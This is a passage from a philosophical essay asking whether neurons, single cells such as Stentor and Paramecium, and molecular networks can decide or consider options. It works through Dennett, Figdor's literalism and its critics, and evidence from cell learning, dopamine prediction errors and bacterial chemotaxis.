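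Dennett wanted this weaker sense to avoid an old problem. If we explain how a person sees by imagining a little man in the head who looks at pictures, we still have to explain how the little man sees. In a passage from the 1970s, quoted at length in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018), Dennett proposed using many little men, each stupider than the whole. An AI programmer divides a task that takes intelligence among subagents that each do less, then divides their tasks in turn, until the last subagents need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can do that, so nothing intelligent remains unexplained.

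The worked chess search fits this description closely. It chose a move by using one routine to list moves, another to score positions, and a third to compare scores. The third received −5 and 0 and returned 0, which takes no knowledge of chess. A simple circuit can compare two positive binary numbers, padded to the same length, by checking their digits from the left until it finds a place where they differ. The number with a 1 in that place is larger.

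Bennett and Hacker find the weaker sense of "believes" useless. They ask whether sort of believing something gives a part of the brain a reason to act, or a sort of reason for a sort of action. They say the child meets some of the criteria for believing that her father is a doctor, since she can answer questions and point at his office, but a part of her brain meets none of them.

Dennett has a good answer for the chess program. We can spell out exactly what the comparing routine shares with something that chooses and what it lacks, so "sort of chooses" is harmless shorthand for a design we already understand. Such shorthand is riskier in neuroscience, where nobody knows the design. Bennett and Hacker's best example is patients whose surgeons cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain. If researchers show such a patient a picture that reaches only the right half, his left hand may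 pick out a matching object, and he may then invent a reason for the choice. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga's explanation was that the left hemisphere doesn't know what the right one has seen and makes up an interpretation. Bennett and Hacker reply that the severed fibres explain part of what happens and that talk of knowledge only hides how much is still unexplained. They seem right that it adds little here, since we can predict the same behaviour by saying that signals from the picture don't reach the areas that control speech.

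Dennett's scheme supports the level claim at the bottom, where the transistors only switch. It doesn't support a sharp division higher up, because the routines above the transistors also get intentional descriptions, in weaker senses at lower levels. The scheme also doesn't address whether a neuron must be at the bottom.

### Neurons with interests of their own

Dennett originally put neurons at or near the bottom level. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he changed his mind and wrote that neurons play "more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles" than the obedient clerks he had once imagined. Like any free-living cell, a neuron has to obtain energy and repair itself. Dennett suggested that neurons also "want" to connect with one another in ways that help them anticipate their inputs. He still held that the bottom level is mechanical, but he now placed it inside the cell, at the level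 of motor proteins and the tiny tubes they travel along.

Gessell and De Brigard, two of his former students, think this does more than move the lowest level. In the original scheme, descriptions needed less intentional language at each step down. Now a subagent that does almost nothing clever may consist of neurons that want things, so intentional language returns at the level where it was supposed to become unnecessary.

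Gessell and De Brigard's main worry is that the two ways of dividing up a brain may not match. Suppose a psychologist divides memory into a subagent that stores and a subagent that retrieves, then looks for each in the brain. Suppose also that a certain network of neurons is best understood as predicting whether some property P is present, because P matters to those neurons. P may not appear in the psychologist's account of memory. When the network becomes active during a memory test, should the researcher conclude that it is retrieving something or predicting P? Gessell and De Brigard doubt that the two accounts have to map neatly onto each other, although much of cognitive neuroscience proceeds as if they do.

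Neurons could have interests of their own without making Dennett's explanation circular, provided that the explanation of, say, recognising a face doesn't rely on neurons that recognise faces in the same full sense. Similarly, a description of how a firm's accounts department checks invoices can be correct without mentioning that the clerks want to be home by six. But an auditor who knew only what the clerks wanted couldn't work out what the department was for, which is the difficulty that Gessell and De Brigard describe.

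The evidence that neurons are agents is thinner. Gessell and De Brigard list several discoveries, including that neurons pass signals through direct links without a synapse, release chemicals that influence whole circuits, send genetic messages to one another, and seem to carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. These discoveries show that a neuron is much more than an on-off switch, but not that it represents anything it might do next, since a system can be complicated, as weather is, without representing anything. By the standard Dennett applies to the lectern, the intentional stance is worth taking towards neurons only if it improves our predictions of what they do.

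### A model of deciding

The philosopher Carrie Figdor has the most direct answer to Bennett and Hacker. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018) she defends *literalism*, the view that when scientists say that neurons predict or that fruit flies decide, the words refer to the same kinds of process as they do when applied to people. Her case relies on mathematical models that fit both, and her main example is the drift-diffusion model of decision. Roger Ratcliff introduced the model in 1978 to explain how people recognise items they have memorised, and psychologists now use it for many quick choices between two options. Its basic equation is

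dx = v dt + s dW.

Here x is the balance of evidence so far, and it starts at 0. In each short interval dt, x drifts towards the correct answer at rate v, while noise of strength s pushes it either way (dW is the random part). The decision comes when x reaches a threshold, +a for one answer or −a for the other. A harder comparison has a lower drift rate.

A version with whole steps shows how it works. Suppose a fly is choosing between two tubes, and the odour is stronger on the right. Each sniff adds 1 to a running count if the right seems stronger and subtracts 1 if the left does. The fly goes right when the count reaches +3 and left when it reaches −3. If a proportion p of its sniffs are correct, the chance that it chooses correctly with a threshold of a is

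1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^a).

For a hard comparison, in which 60% of sniffs are correct, this gives 1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)³), or 77%.

| Comparison | Correct sniffs | Threshold | Correct choices | Average number of sniffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 3 | 98% | 4.8 |
| Hard | 60% | 3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| Hard, with a more cautious fly | 60% | 5 | 88% | 19.2 |

The fly takes longer to make the hard comparison and gets it wrong more often. It can regain some accuracy by gathering more evidence before it chooses, but then it takes much longer.

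Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, describes how DasGupta and colleagues applied the model to real flies in 2014. They trained flies to tell the stronger of two concentrations of an odour from the weaker, then varied the difference between them. As the model predicts, the flies did worse when the concentrations were close. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took longer than normal flies to reach similar accuracy. In the toy version, a fly that needed twice as long for each sniff would also be slower but just as accurate, since its count would follow the same odds at half the speed.

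### The case for literalism

Psychologists already treat the model as a model of deciding when they apply it to people, and it also fits flies. Figdor argues that the simplest explanation is that "decision" refers to the same kind of process in both cases. She makes the same argument about neurons, using a model of learning that fits recordings from dopamine neurons.

Literalism is a claim about what psychological words refer to. It allows that "flies decide" could turn out to be false, but only in the same way that "the baby decided" could be. In *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a post summarising her view, Figdor compares psychological words with "water". People talked about water long before they knew any chemistry, and chemistry later clarified what they had been talking about. Similarly, we learn what vision is from our own case, but nobody thinks a mantis shrimp's very different eyes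 mean that it only sort of sees.

Smortchkova explains, in a review also titled *Pieces of Mind*, that Figdor gives the same reply to Bennett and Hacker. Figdor thinks that human behaviour is no longer the main standard for applying psychological words, since successful models now provide evidence too. This is a good reply to the charge that such sentences are senseless, because scientists use the model to make predictions about flies and check them, which would be hard to do with nonsense. But the reply doesn't yet show that the predictions are about deciding in the ordinary sense.

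### Cars, pollen and a shared equation

Drayson objects that two things described by the same equation need not share a property. Engineers use models of flowing liquids to predict traffic because density and flow are related in similar ways on a motorway and in a pipe, but this does not make traffic a liquid.

An even closer example is a pollen grain in a channel of moving water, which the drift-diffusion equation also describes. Here v is the speed at which the current carries the grain towards one wall, and s is the strength of the random jostling. The grain will "choose" a wall, more slowly and less reliably when the current is weak.

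According to Drayson, Figdor considers a similar case and says that if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, this would be some evidence that the water made decisions, but we would have legitimate scientific reasons to reject that conclusion. Drayson thinks the same could be true of flies. Other models of decision describe a system that formulates a problem, identifies a goal, recalls the available options and picks a rule for evaluating them. Nobody has successfully applied those models to flies, and Drayson counts this as evidence against the claim that flies decide. Figdor answers that such models take an idealised human as the standard. But Drayson points out that psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model for humans too, and that the other models are abstract enough for a suitable computer to fit them.

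Drayson is right about the equation. The fly may differ from the pollen grain in having an internal state that stands for the balance of evidence and can be wrong about which odour is stronger, whereas the grain's position doesn't stand for anything. A good fit between the equation and the fly's choices doesn't establish that the fly has such a state, so researchers have to look in its nervous system for whatever corresponds to x.

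### Has the word only been stretched?

Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, a commentary in *Mind and Language*, argues that most scientific uses of this kind merely extend senses the words already had, which may be behaviourist. On this view, "the fly decided" could mean roughly that the fly behaved in a certain pattern, without implying anything about what went on inside it.

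Figdor replies to this kind of view in general, without naming Machery. In another post, *The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she says that literalism is compatible with behaviourism as long as the behaviourism applies to everyone. Someone may hold that deciding is just a pattern of behaviour in flies and people alike. She rejects combining a behaviourist reading for flies with a richer one for people, unless somebody can justify the difference without assuming that humans are special. She has the same objection to Dennett's talk of "sort of" beliefs, because he treats the human case as the real thing and ranks everything else by its distance from us.

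But Machery could distinguish two senses of "decides" without ranking anything by its resemblance to humans. A weaker sense would apply to anything with the right pattern of behaviour, and a stronger sense only to systems that compare options. The search program and the table of stored moves played identically, but only the search program considered alternatives, so only it decided in the stronger sense. We can then ask which sense applies to a given fly, person or program.

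### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, makes a different objection by imagining a world where people live among automata that look and behave exactly like them but have no minds. All the people die except one man, who doesn't know that only automata are left. He infers that the others have minds, since that is the simplest explanation of why they behave as he does, but he is wrong. García Rodríguez concludes that once somebody seriously asks whether others have minds at all, we can't answer by appealing to simplicity. If we already grant that they do, simplicity may help us work out what they are thinking.

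He thinks the same is true of the drift-diffusion model. If we grant that flies make decisions, the model can help to show how they do it, but it can't show that they make decisions at all. Figdor herself writes that the fly study wasn't meant to show this.

In *Reply to Figdor* (2020), García Rodríguez reports Figdor's response that her main argument rests on scientific practice, and that scientists do nothing wrong when they extend a model to flies on the assumption that flies are doing something cognitive. He agrees, but argues that the scientists were never trying to find out how far psychological words extend. Figdor is, so she can't take their assumption as her answer. That seems correct, although the story of the automata proves less than he suggests, because the survivor could have reasoned sensibly from limited evidence and still reached a false belief.

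García Rodríguez proposes that psychological words work like "fruit". Apples are typical fruits. Cucumbers are less typical because they aren't sweet or eaten for dessert, but they aren't lesser fruits. He suggests that a process can likewise count as cognitive by having some features from an open-ended list, which includes flexible behaviour, conscious feeling and fitting a relevant mathematical model. On this view, humans are typical cases, while flies and neurons are less typical but still real ones. According to him, Figdor finds this compatible with literalism but suspects that it reintroduces a ranking.

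The proposal is probably too generous. He says a process qualifies if it has at least one feature on the list, and the pollen grain fits the equation. He could reply that the model counts only when scientists interpret it as a model of deciding. But the list was supposed to help determine whether they are entitled to that interpretation.

Smortchkova's point limits literalism the most. The models that psychologists first applied to humans were already highly abstract versions of everyday capacities, so "decision" may have been a technical term from the start. A person in such an experiment may watch moving dots and press a button to report which way most of them are going. The model describes how evidence accumulates about the dots that are there now. Nothing in it represents two futures and evaluates each, as a system must do to consider options. Even if Figdor is right that the person and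 the fly do the same thing, that would not settle whether a fly ever considers options.

### Parts that do what the whole does

Most of this debate bears on the capacity claim. Literalism implies that the meaning of "decides" doesn't exclude neurons, which removes one reason for accepting the claim. Drayson and García Rodríguez weaken the evidence that flies and neurons qualify, but neither shows that flies or neurons couldn't qualify.

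Figdor's reply to the worry about little men in the head does bear on the level claim. She denies that the parts of a mind have to be stupider than the whole. A planet and the atoms in it both rotate, and physicists explain both with the same laws, without breaking rotation down into simpler processes that aren't rotation. She thinks deciding could also occur at several levels. Smortchkova answers that some properties, such as colour, aren't like this, since physicists explain an object's colour by how it reflects light, not by the colours of its parts. We may need to find out case by case which pattern a psychological capacity follows.

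Even if deciding is like rotating, the level claim still holds for particular descriptions. A Ferris wheel may turn once every ten minutes while its motor shaft turns thousands of times. Both turn, but only the wheel turns once every ten minutes. Similarly, a monkey and one of its neurons might both decide something, but "decided to look left" could still be true only of the monkey.

Luke Roelofs, commenting on one of Figdor's posts, asked her about a rule that would completely protect the level claim. Under this rule, a psychological word would apply only to the largest system that qualifies, so a neuron that is part of a deciding animal could not itself decide. Figdor rejects the rule, and it does have a strange result. A neuron kept alive in a dish might decide things, then stop deciding once someone put it back in a brain, even if it kept doing exactly what it had done before.

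## Do single neurons and other single cells meet the criteria?

Anyone who defends the capacity claim has to explain the behaviour of *Stentor roeseli*, a single-celled pond organism. *Stentor* is trumpet-shaped and just big enough to see without a microscope. It fixes its narrow end to a scrap of algae with mucus and beats the tiny hairs, or cilia, around its wide end to draw food into its mouth. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when he kept squirting powder at a *Stentor*, it first bent away, then altered the beat of its cilia, then contracted onto its base, and finally let go and swam off.

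Two psychologists tried to repeat this in the 1960s, but they couldn't get the right species and used a relative that tends to swim rather than stay in place. It swam away, and because of that result specialists dismissed Jennings's account for half a century. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, obtained the right species from a pond in Manchester. Jennings's powder rarely worked for them, so they used plastic beads in a weak solution of the poison sodium azide. They released pulses of beads near each cell through a fine glass needle and filmed the cell's response.

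The cells varied a lot, and few went through the whole sequence. All 44 cells that let go had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent away or altered their cilia at some point. Among the cells that both contracted and gave one of these milder responses, the milder response came first in 40 of 44 cases.

That last figure is good evidence of an order, since chance would give about 22. The other two are weaker evidence, because Dexter and colleagues compared them with a benchmark of one half, and there is no particular reason to expect an unrelated behaviour in half the cells. Contracting may also just be part of how the cell lets go.

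### An ordered repertoire with a random ending

After each contraction, a cell either relaxed again or detached. Dexter and colleagues plotted the proportion of cells still attached after one contraction, two contractions and so on, and found that it fell exponentially at a rate of 0.689. The chance of letting go after any one contraction is then

1 − e^(−0.689) = 0.50.

The published sequences show the same pattern. Of the 44 cells, 25 let go after their first contraction, and 9 of the remaining 19 let go after their second. Each cell seems to have an even chance of letting go after each contraction, whatever happened before.

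The odds may be less even than this suggests, because the calculation includes only cells that detached. About two dozen others never detached while being filmed, including one that contracted 20 times after a single pulse. Including their contractions gives about 170 contractions and 44 detachments, or roughly one detachment for every four contractions.

A very simple machine could produce the sequence of behavior that Dexter and colleagues describe as the cell changing its mind about how to respond. The machine needs only a dial that moves up one notch with each irritation. The first notch makes the machine bend, the next alters its cilia, and the last makes it contract and then let go with a fixed probability. The dial records how much irritation the machine has received, but nothing in the machine represents swimming away before it does so. It is a reactive system with a memory and some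 randomness. The chess program that worked out every legal move and then picked one at random came closer to considering options, because it at least represented the positions it was choosing between.

The cell may not even need the dial if a little azide makes it bend and a lot makes it leave, because the sequence of responses would then follow the rising dose. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the cell was reacting to the arrival of a pulse, its length, or the build-up of azide around the cell. They also timed the pulses by eye, giving another when a cell seemed to have settled, so they couldn't match each response to a particular pulse. They did have some evidence that the irritation caused the responses, since only 10 of 70 cells showed any of the four behaviours before the first pulse.

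This evidence doesn't rule out that *Stentor* compares its options. Dexter and colleagues suggest that the order of its responses evolved because moving is a disadvantage for a cell that has found a good place to feed. If so, the comparison may have happened entirely through natural selection, as it happened in the search program when someone used it to fill in a table of chess moves. Researchers could test whether the cell itself compares anything by separately varying the food where it sits and how well it fared the last time it moved. If the amount of irritation it tolerates depended on both, that would begin to look like a comparison. If it depended only on the local food, the response could be a reflex with two inputs, irritation and food.

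The evidence is no better for threats. The azide is already in the water, so a cell that contracts may be responding to a harm that has begun. A harmless tap is a better test, because a cell that contracts in response has arguably mistaken the tap for a threat. *Stentor* learns to ignore such taps, and according to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, a review of work on single-celled organisms, this learning involves discrete changes in the state of the cell. Part of the explanation lies in the channels that open when something touches the cell's membrane. If these simply become less responsive with use, the learning doesn't show that the cell has found out that the taps are harmless, because the cell needs no state that stands for danger or its absence.

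We have no evidence that the cell has a goal state that can change separately from what it registers, so we can't conclude that it gives up a goal, such as feeding at that spot, when it lets go. If the cell is equally likely to let go however often it has been disturbed, it isn't responding to mounting evidence that the spot is bad.

### The wire and the bacteria

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal that has learned that a bell comes before food may respond to the bell as if the food were on its way. This bears on the criteria because the animal responds before the food comes. If a cell could learn in this way, something in it might stand for food or harm that hasn't arrived yet.

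In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021), Gershman, Balbi and colleagues reopened a dispute from the 1950s about whether *Paramecium*, a swimming single-celled organism that eats bacteria, can learn. The psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into a dish of *Paramecium* for 15 seconds, coating it with bacteria on every third trial. When she then tested the cells with a clean wire, more of them clung to it than before training, and more than in an untrained group. Cells exposed only to a clean wire showed no such change.

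Gelber's critics thought the bacteria had changed the dish rather than the cells. Donald Jensen found many bacteria left near the wire after training, so the cells might have been gathering where food remained. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the dish between trials and had used far fewer bacteria than Jensen. She had also found that the cells didn't approach the wire in the dark, which is hard to explain if they were only following food.

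Katz and Deterline repeated her result, but when they stirred the dish vigorously after the last training trial and tested again, the effect disappeared. They concluded that stirring had dispersed the leftover bacteria. Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that stirring taught the cells that food was now everywhere, so the wire no longer predicted it. Animals do stop responding to a signal under such conditions, but they usually learn this from repeated experience, and one stir just before a test provides little. A better objection, which Gershman and colleagues quote from a 1960s review, is that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze immediately after being shaken.

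Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning. That seems too confident, because much of the dispute depended on what was left in the water. A more decisive test would be to move trained cells to clean fluid, let them settle and then offer them a clean wire. But Gershman and colleagues argue persuasively that critics of such work often accepted weak experiments when those gave the expected negative result.

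A later experiment is more relevant to threats. In 1979 Todd Hennessey and colleagues paired a vibration with an electric shock, and the paramecia came to avoid the vibration. If this was conditioning, a cell responded to a harm before it happened, and it would be wrong whenever the shock didn't follow. The simplest alternative is that shocks make a cell more reactive to any stimulus. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says that an experiment of this design didn't rule out such effects, whereas Gershman and colleagues report that avoidance disappeared when the vibrations and shocks came at unrelated times, which is good evidence against that explanation. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues, 2019) made a similar claim for another kind of cell.

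Even genuine conditioning doesn't show that the cell represents a future shock, because training may only have connected the vibration to the avoidance response. Psychologists distinguish these possibilities in rats by teaching a rat that a signal means a certain food, then making the food unappealing, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. If the rat then responds less to the signal without any retraining, the signal must have been linked to something about the food. Researchers could try the same test with Gelber's wire and well-fed paramecia. A positive result would be evidence that paramecia meet the first criterion for considering options, though still only for one outcome at a time.

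### Cells that count pulses

People remember more from several short lessons than from one long one. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, looked for the same effect in cells without synapses. They used two laboratory cell lines, and the main one came from a neuroblastoma, a tumour of immature nerve tissue. They gave the cells a gene for luciferase, a light-producing protein. The gene was controlled by CREB, a protein that switches genes on and helps neurons form lasting memories. In place of lessons, the cells received three-minute pulses of two drugs that activate the enzymes that in turn activate CREB.

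Four hours after the treatment began, cells that had received four pulses ten minutes apart had made about 1.4 times as much luciferase as cells that had received one pulse. By 24 hours the ratio had grown to 2.8, because the effect of the single pulse had largely faded. The researchers also gave some cells the same total dose as the four pulses, but in one continuous 12-minute pulse. A day later, these cells had produced less luciferase than cells given four separate pulses. The advantage of spacing disappeared when the researchers blocked either CREB or ERK, an enzyme that acts on CREB.

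The cells' response to one of the drugs, given alone, gives a clue to how this works. It hardly depended on how long each pulse lasted but depended strongly on the number of pulses. After a day, luciferase was 29% above normal with one pulse and 391% above normal with four. A device that counted pulses, regardless of their length, would behave like this. If its count also decayed slowly, pulses far apart would add up less, and ten-minute gaps between pulses did produce a stronger response than gaps of twenty or thirty minutes.

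Kukushkin told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that "this is not metaphorical memory" because it is the same process with the same evolutionary origin. He may be right about the process, but the experiment measured only part of it. The drugs activated the enzymes directly, so the cells didn't have to detect anything in their surroundings, and the cells had no way to use the luciferase, which stood in for memory. *Engineering Basal Cognition*, published in 2026, describes minimal genetic circuits for the spacing effect and two other simple forms of learning. If a few genes are enough to produce the spacing effect, the effect isn't evidence of anything more sophisticated in the cell. The luciferase recorded the cell's past, but the experiment didn't require the cell to represent or evaluate a future.

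### A neuron that stores an interval

Some neurons seem to remember when an event will happen. In the standard experiment, an animal hears a tone, and a fixed time later a puff of air hits its eye. *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell* explains that after enough repetitions the animal blinks just before the puff. The timing depends on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that normally fire all the time and inhibit the cells they connect to. When certain Purkinje cells pause, the eyelid closes.

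Many neuroscientists thought that the timing came from cells upstream of the Purkinje cell rather than from the Purkinje cell itself. *Flow of Time* describes this account, in which a tone starts a changing pattern of activity across a huge population of granule cells, and the Purkinje cell learns which part of the pattern comes just before the puff.

In 2014 Johansson and colleagues bypassed the supposed clock. They replaced the tone with direct electrical stimulation of the fibres that run from the granule cells to the Purkinje cell, and the puff with stimulation of the fibre that normally carries its signal. As *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* describes, the Purkinje cell still learned a pause with the right timing. Across different intervals, its firing was lowest about 75 milliseconds before the second stimulus was due, so a cell trained on a 300-millisecond interval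 would be quietest after about 225. The timing persisted when the researchers blocked nearby inhibitory neurons, which might have shaped the pause. In a related experiment, blocking one type of receptor disrupted the pause.

*Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* calls the Purkinje cell the location of the memory for the interval. In *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021) proposed a chemical process that could store it there. But an experiment that removes the upstream clock shows only what a Purkinje cell can do without it, and in an intact animal both the clock and the cell may contribute. The 2026 review *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* still lists timing by granule cells alongside learned pauses in Purkinje cells.

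If the interval is stored in the cell, the learned pause comes close to representing something that hasn't happened. It prepares for a puff still 75 milliseconds away, and if the puff doesn't come, the preparation was a mistake. This is more than the azide experiment shows for *Stentor*. A kitchen timer also stores an interval, and it rings even if the oven is empty. But the Purkinje cell learned its interval from experience, which on Dretske's account gives the pause a function it can fail to perform.

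However, the cell represents one coming event and has one learned response to it, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to a choice. The puff also threatens the animal's eye but does no harm to the neuron, which is deep in the cerebellum.

### The error that dopamine neurons carry

Dopamine neurons make the same problem clearer, because there is a precise account of what they signal. The account comes from computer science, where a program can learn to predict reward by *temporal-difference learning*. At each moment, the program has an estimate V of how much reward is still to come. When it moves to the next moment, it calculates an error:

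δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is any reward that has just arrived, and γ discounts later rewards. A positive error means things turned out better than predicted, so the program raises its estimate for the earlier moment.

Suppose a light comes on without warning, and after a short wait a monkey gets juice worth 1. To keep the sums simple, we can set γ to 1, start both estimates at 0 and correct each by half of the error that follows it. The estimate before the light stays at 0, because nothing predicts when the light will come on.

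| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Third | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| After many trials | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, with no juice | +1 | 0 | −1 |

On the second trial, for example, the estimate for the wait has risen to 0.5, so the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 when the wait begins and 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 when the juice arrives. With practice, the error moves from the juice to the light.

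In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) showed that recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys look very much like this. The neurons fired a burst when the monkey got unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice did not come after the signal, their firing dropped below its normal rate at about the moment the juice was due.

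In the table, the error moves from the juice back through the wait to the light, and Amo and colleagues reported in 2022 that dopamine activity in mice shifted gradually in this way. Dabney and colleagues argued in 2020 that different dopamine neurons work with different predictions. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, with equal chances. If a neuron gives good and bad errors equal weight, its prediction will settle at 5. If it gives good errors three times the weight of bad ones, its prediction will settle at 7.5. A reward of 6 then raises the firing of the first neuron and lowers the firing of the second. Researchers call the second neuron optimistic, but the word describes only the ratio of those weights. Jeong and colleagues disputed the whole approach in 2022, arguing that dopamine release in mice fits better with learning that works backward from a reward to its likely causes.

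These disputes over which signal the neurons carry don't affect who the signal is for. It is for the monkey, which drinks the juice. The neuron is like a fuel gauge, which carries information about petrol, and can be wrong, but has no use for petrol. It is also more like the chess program's routine for comparing two scores than like the whole program. It receives something like a prediction and an outcome, and passes on the difference. The monkey may use that difference to choose between two levers, but the choice also depends on a great deal outside the neuron.

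Schultz (2015) collected his data one neuron at a time, looking at reward from the tip of a microelectrode, as he describes it. But the experimenters could interpret the recordings as errors in predicting reward only because they also knew what the monkey had learned and what it was being given to drink. Figdor's argument that a model of learning applies literally to these neurons may therefore be right about the signal without giving us any reason to think a neuron wants anything.

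A neuron has a goal of its own only if its behavior depends on whether some result comes about for it. One test is to give the neuron's firing a new effect and see whether the neuron then fires at different times. Kenton and colleagues applied this test to the mouse on the ice, and one recent theory predicts that many neurons would pass it.

### The neuron as a controller

Moore, Genkin and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller* that a neuron uses its output to steer its surroundings towards a desired state. These surroundings include the neurons it connects to and, through muscles and senses, the outside world. The neuron's output affects its surroundings, which in turn affect its input, so it can register the effects of its own firing.

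The simplest version of the model has one equation:

next x = a·x + b·u.

Here x is the state of the surroundings, which the neuron registers through its input, and u is its output. The number a says how x would change by itself, and b says how strongly the output affects it. The desired state is x = 0. Suppose that a is 1.2 and b is 0.5. If the neuron does nothing, a state of 1 grows to 1.2, then 1.44. If it always produces an output of −(a/b)·x, which is −2.4x, the next state is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. (A negative output can mean firing below the usual rate.)

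The neuron can find the right output from two past cases without being given a or b. In both cases x was 1. When the output was 0, the next state was 1.2, and when the output was 1, the next state was 1.7. If we take 3.4 times the first case and subtract 2.4 times the second, we get a case in which x is 1, the next state is 4.08 − 4.08 = 0, and the output is −2.4, which is the right answer. In the model, the neuron keeps running averages of how its inputs and outputs go together, rather than storing the cases themselves, and uses these averages to adjust the strength of a synapse.

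Moore and colleagues use this model to explain several puzzling facts. A synapse usually gets stronger if its input arrives just before the neuron fires, and weaker if the input arrives just after. An input that arrives just after can't have caused the firing, but it gives a controller information about the effect of its last output. The model also explains why a neuron fires at precise, repeatable times when it receives a varying current, and at erratic times when the current is constant. With a constant current, the past cases are all alike, so the neuron can't combine them into a new one.

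The same weakness appeared in a simulation. After the controller had learned the right response, the researchers changed a and b. Because x was already at zero, the controller produced no output and learned nothing about the change. A small push later sent x far off course. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the output solved the problem, because the controller was then always trying slightly different outputs. Some of the randomness in the brain may serve the same purpose.

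Moore and colleagues say that each of these explanations is only circumstantial evidence, but that together they strongly support the model. The facts also have other explanations. For example, physiologists have usually attributed the erratic firing to noise in the neuron's ion channels. Moore and colleagues also cite recordings in which a neuron's response to its recent inputs and its own recent firing changes with the kind of input it gets. But the experimenters had cut those neurons off from the loop and fed them signals directly, so the recordings can't show that a neuron steers anything.

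Moore and colleagues themselves chose zero as the desired state. They assume that the neuron has a target and show how much would follow. A philosopher could do something similar for the light switch, though without having to explain real measurements.

The model can be tested. In the simulation with noise, the controller changed its response when the effect of its output changed, so by Kenton and colleagues' standard it is an agent with a constant goal. Researchers could connect a living neuron to a computer that adjusts the neuron's input according to its firing, then reverse the connection so that firing raises the input instead of lowering it. If the neuron changed its response until the input returned to its old level, and did so again after another reversal, that would be much better evidence of a goal than the facts explained so far.

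Such a result still wouldn't show that the neuron considers options. The model is appealing because it lets a neuron control its surroundings without representing how they work or predicting what each possible output would do. The neuron goes straight from input to output using what it has learned. It also has no separate goal state, because the target of zero is part of the derivation and nothing in the neuron could be set to a different target. A fuller version of the model includes a cost for producing output. If the cost is high enough, the neuron in the example would halve its response and bring x down only to 0.6. Moore and colleagues suggest that differences in this cost might explain why studies of synapses disagree, but not that a neuron changes the cost because of something it has found out.

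Neurons may still have something at stake. Like *Stentor*, a neuron has to keep itself alive, and too much excitation can kill it. On Jonas's and Di Paolo's views, that could be enough for some events to be bad for the neuron itself. But a neuron's signals are often about something other than its own survival. The dopamine neuron's signal is about the monkey's juice, and the Purkinje cell's pause is about the animal's eye.

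In the table, "not met" means the response the researchers studied, or the model they proposed, lacks the feature. The cell might still have it in some other way. "Unknown" means the evidence fits both a cell that meets the criterion and one that does not. The interests column is based on the assumption that a cell has an interest if it regulates and maintains itself.

| System | Represents something that has not happened | Evaluates and compares two or more options | Registers a coming harm and can be wrong about it | Has an interest of its own | Revises a goal |
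|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stentor* avoiding beads | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Unknown |
| *Paramecium* after conditioning | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Unknown |
| Human cell lines given spaced pulses | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Purkinje cell with a learned pause | Met, if the cell stores the interval | Not met | Met on the same condition, but the harm is to the animal | Met | Not met |
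| Dopamine neuron signalling an error | Met, for the animal's reward | Not met | Unknown | Met | Not met |
| Neuron in the controller model | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

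## Could molecules inside a cell meet the criteria?

Brains consist of molecules, so if people consider options, molecules can implement a system that considers options. Hardly anyone denies this. Chemists have also built simple computing systems directly out of reactions. *Closing the Loop* (2024) describes experiments in which Dueñas-Díez and Pérez-Mercader made reactions in a single vessel work as automata that recognise patterns. The University of Twente's *calculating with chemical reactions with a memory* describes a system with a memory that needs only three enzymes.

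A chess program running on a large enough chemical computer would be another example of the level claim. Whether a network of molecules could itself have options is a different question. The network that steers a bacterium is a good place to start, because biologists know nearly every molecule in it.

### How a bacterium steers

*Escherichia coli* swims by turning several long filaments. When the motors at their bases turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When some motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a random new direction. A cell swimming towards food tumbles less often, so its runs in that direction last longer and it drifts towards the food, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis.

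In 1972 Macnab and Koshland rapidly mixed bacteria into a solution containing more of a chemical that attracts them. The concentration around each cell rose, but it was the same on every side. The bacteria still swam more smoothly for a while. They must have been comparing the current concentration with the recent one, since it didn't differ between the two ends of the cell.

The fast part of the mechanism begins at receptors in the cell's membrane. CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, becomes less active when they bind the attractant. Active CheA puts phosphate groups on a small protein, CheY, which then diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. So when there is more attractant, CheA is less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell tumbles less often.

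The slow part resets the receptors. One enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups to them, which makes CheA more active. Another, CheB, removes methyl groups, mainly from receptors whose CheA is active. A toy model shows what this does. Let

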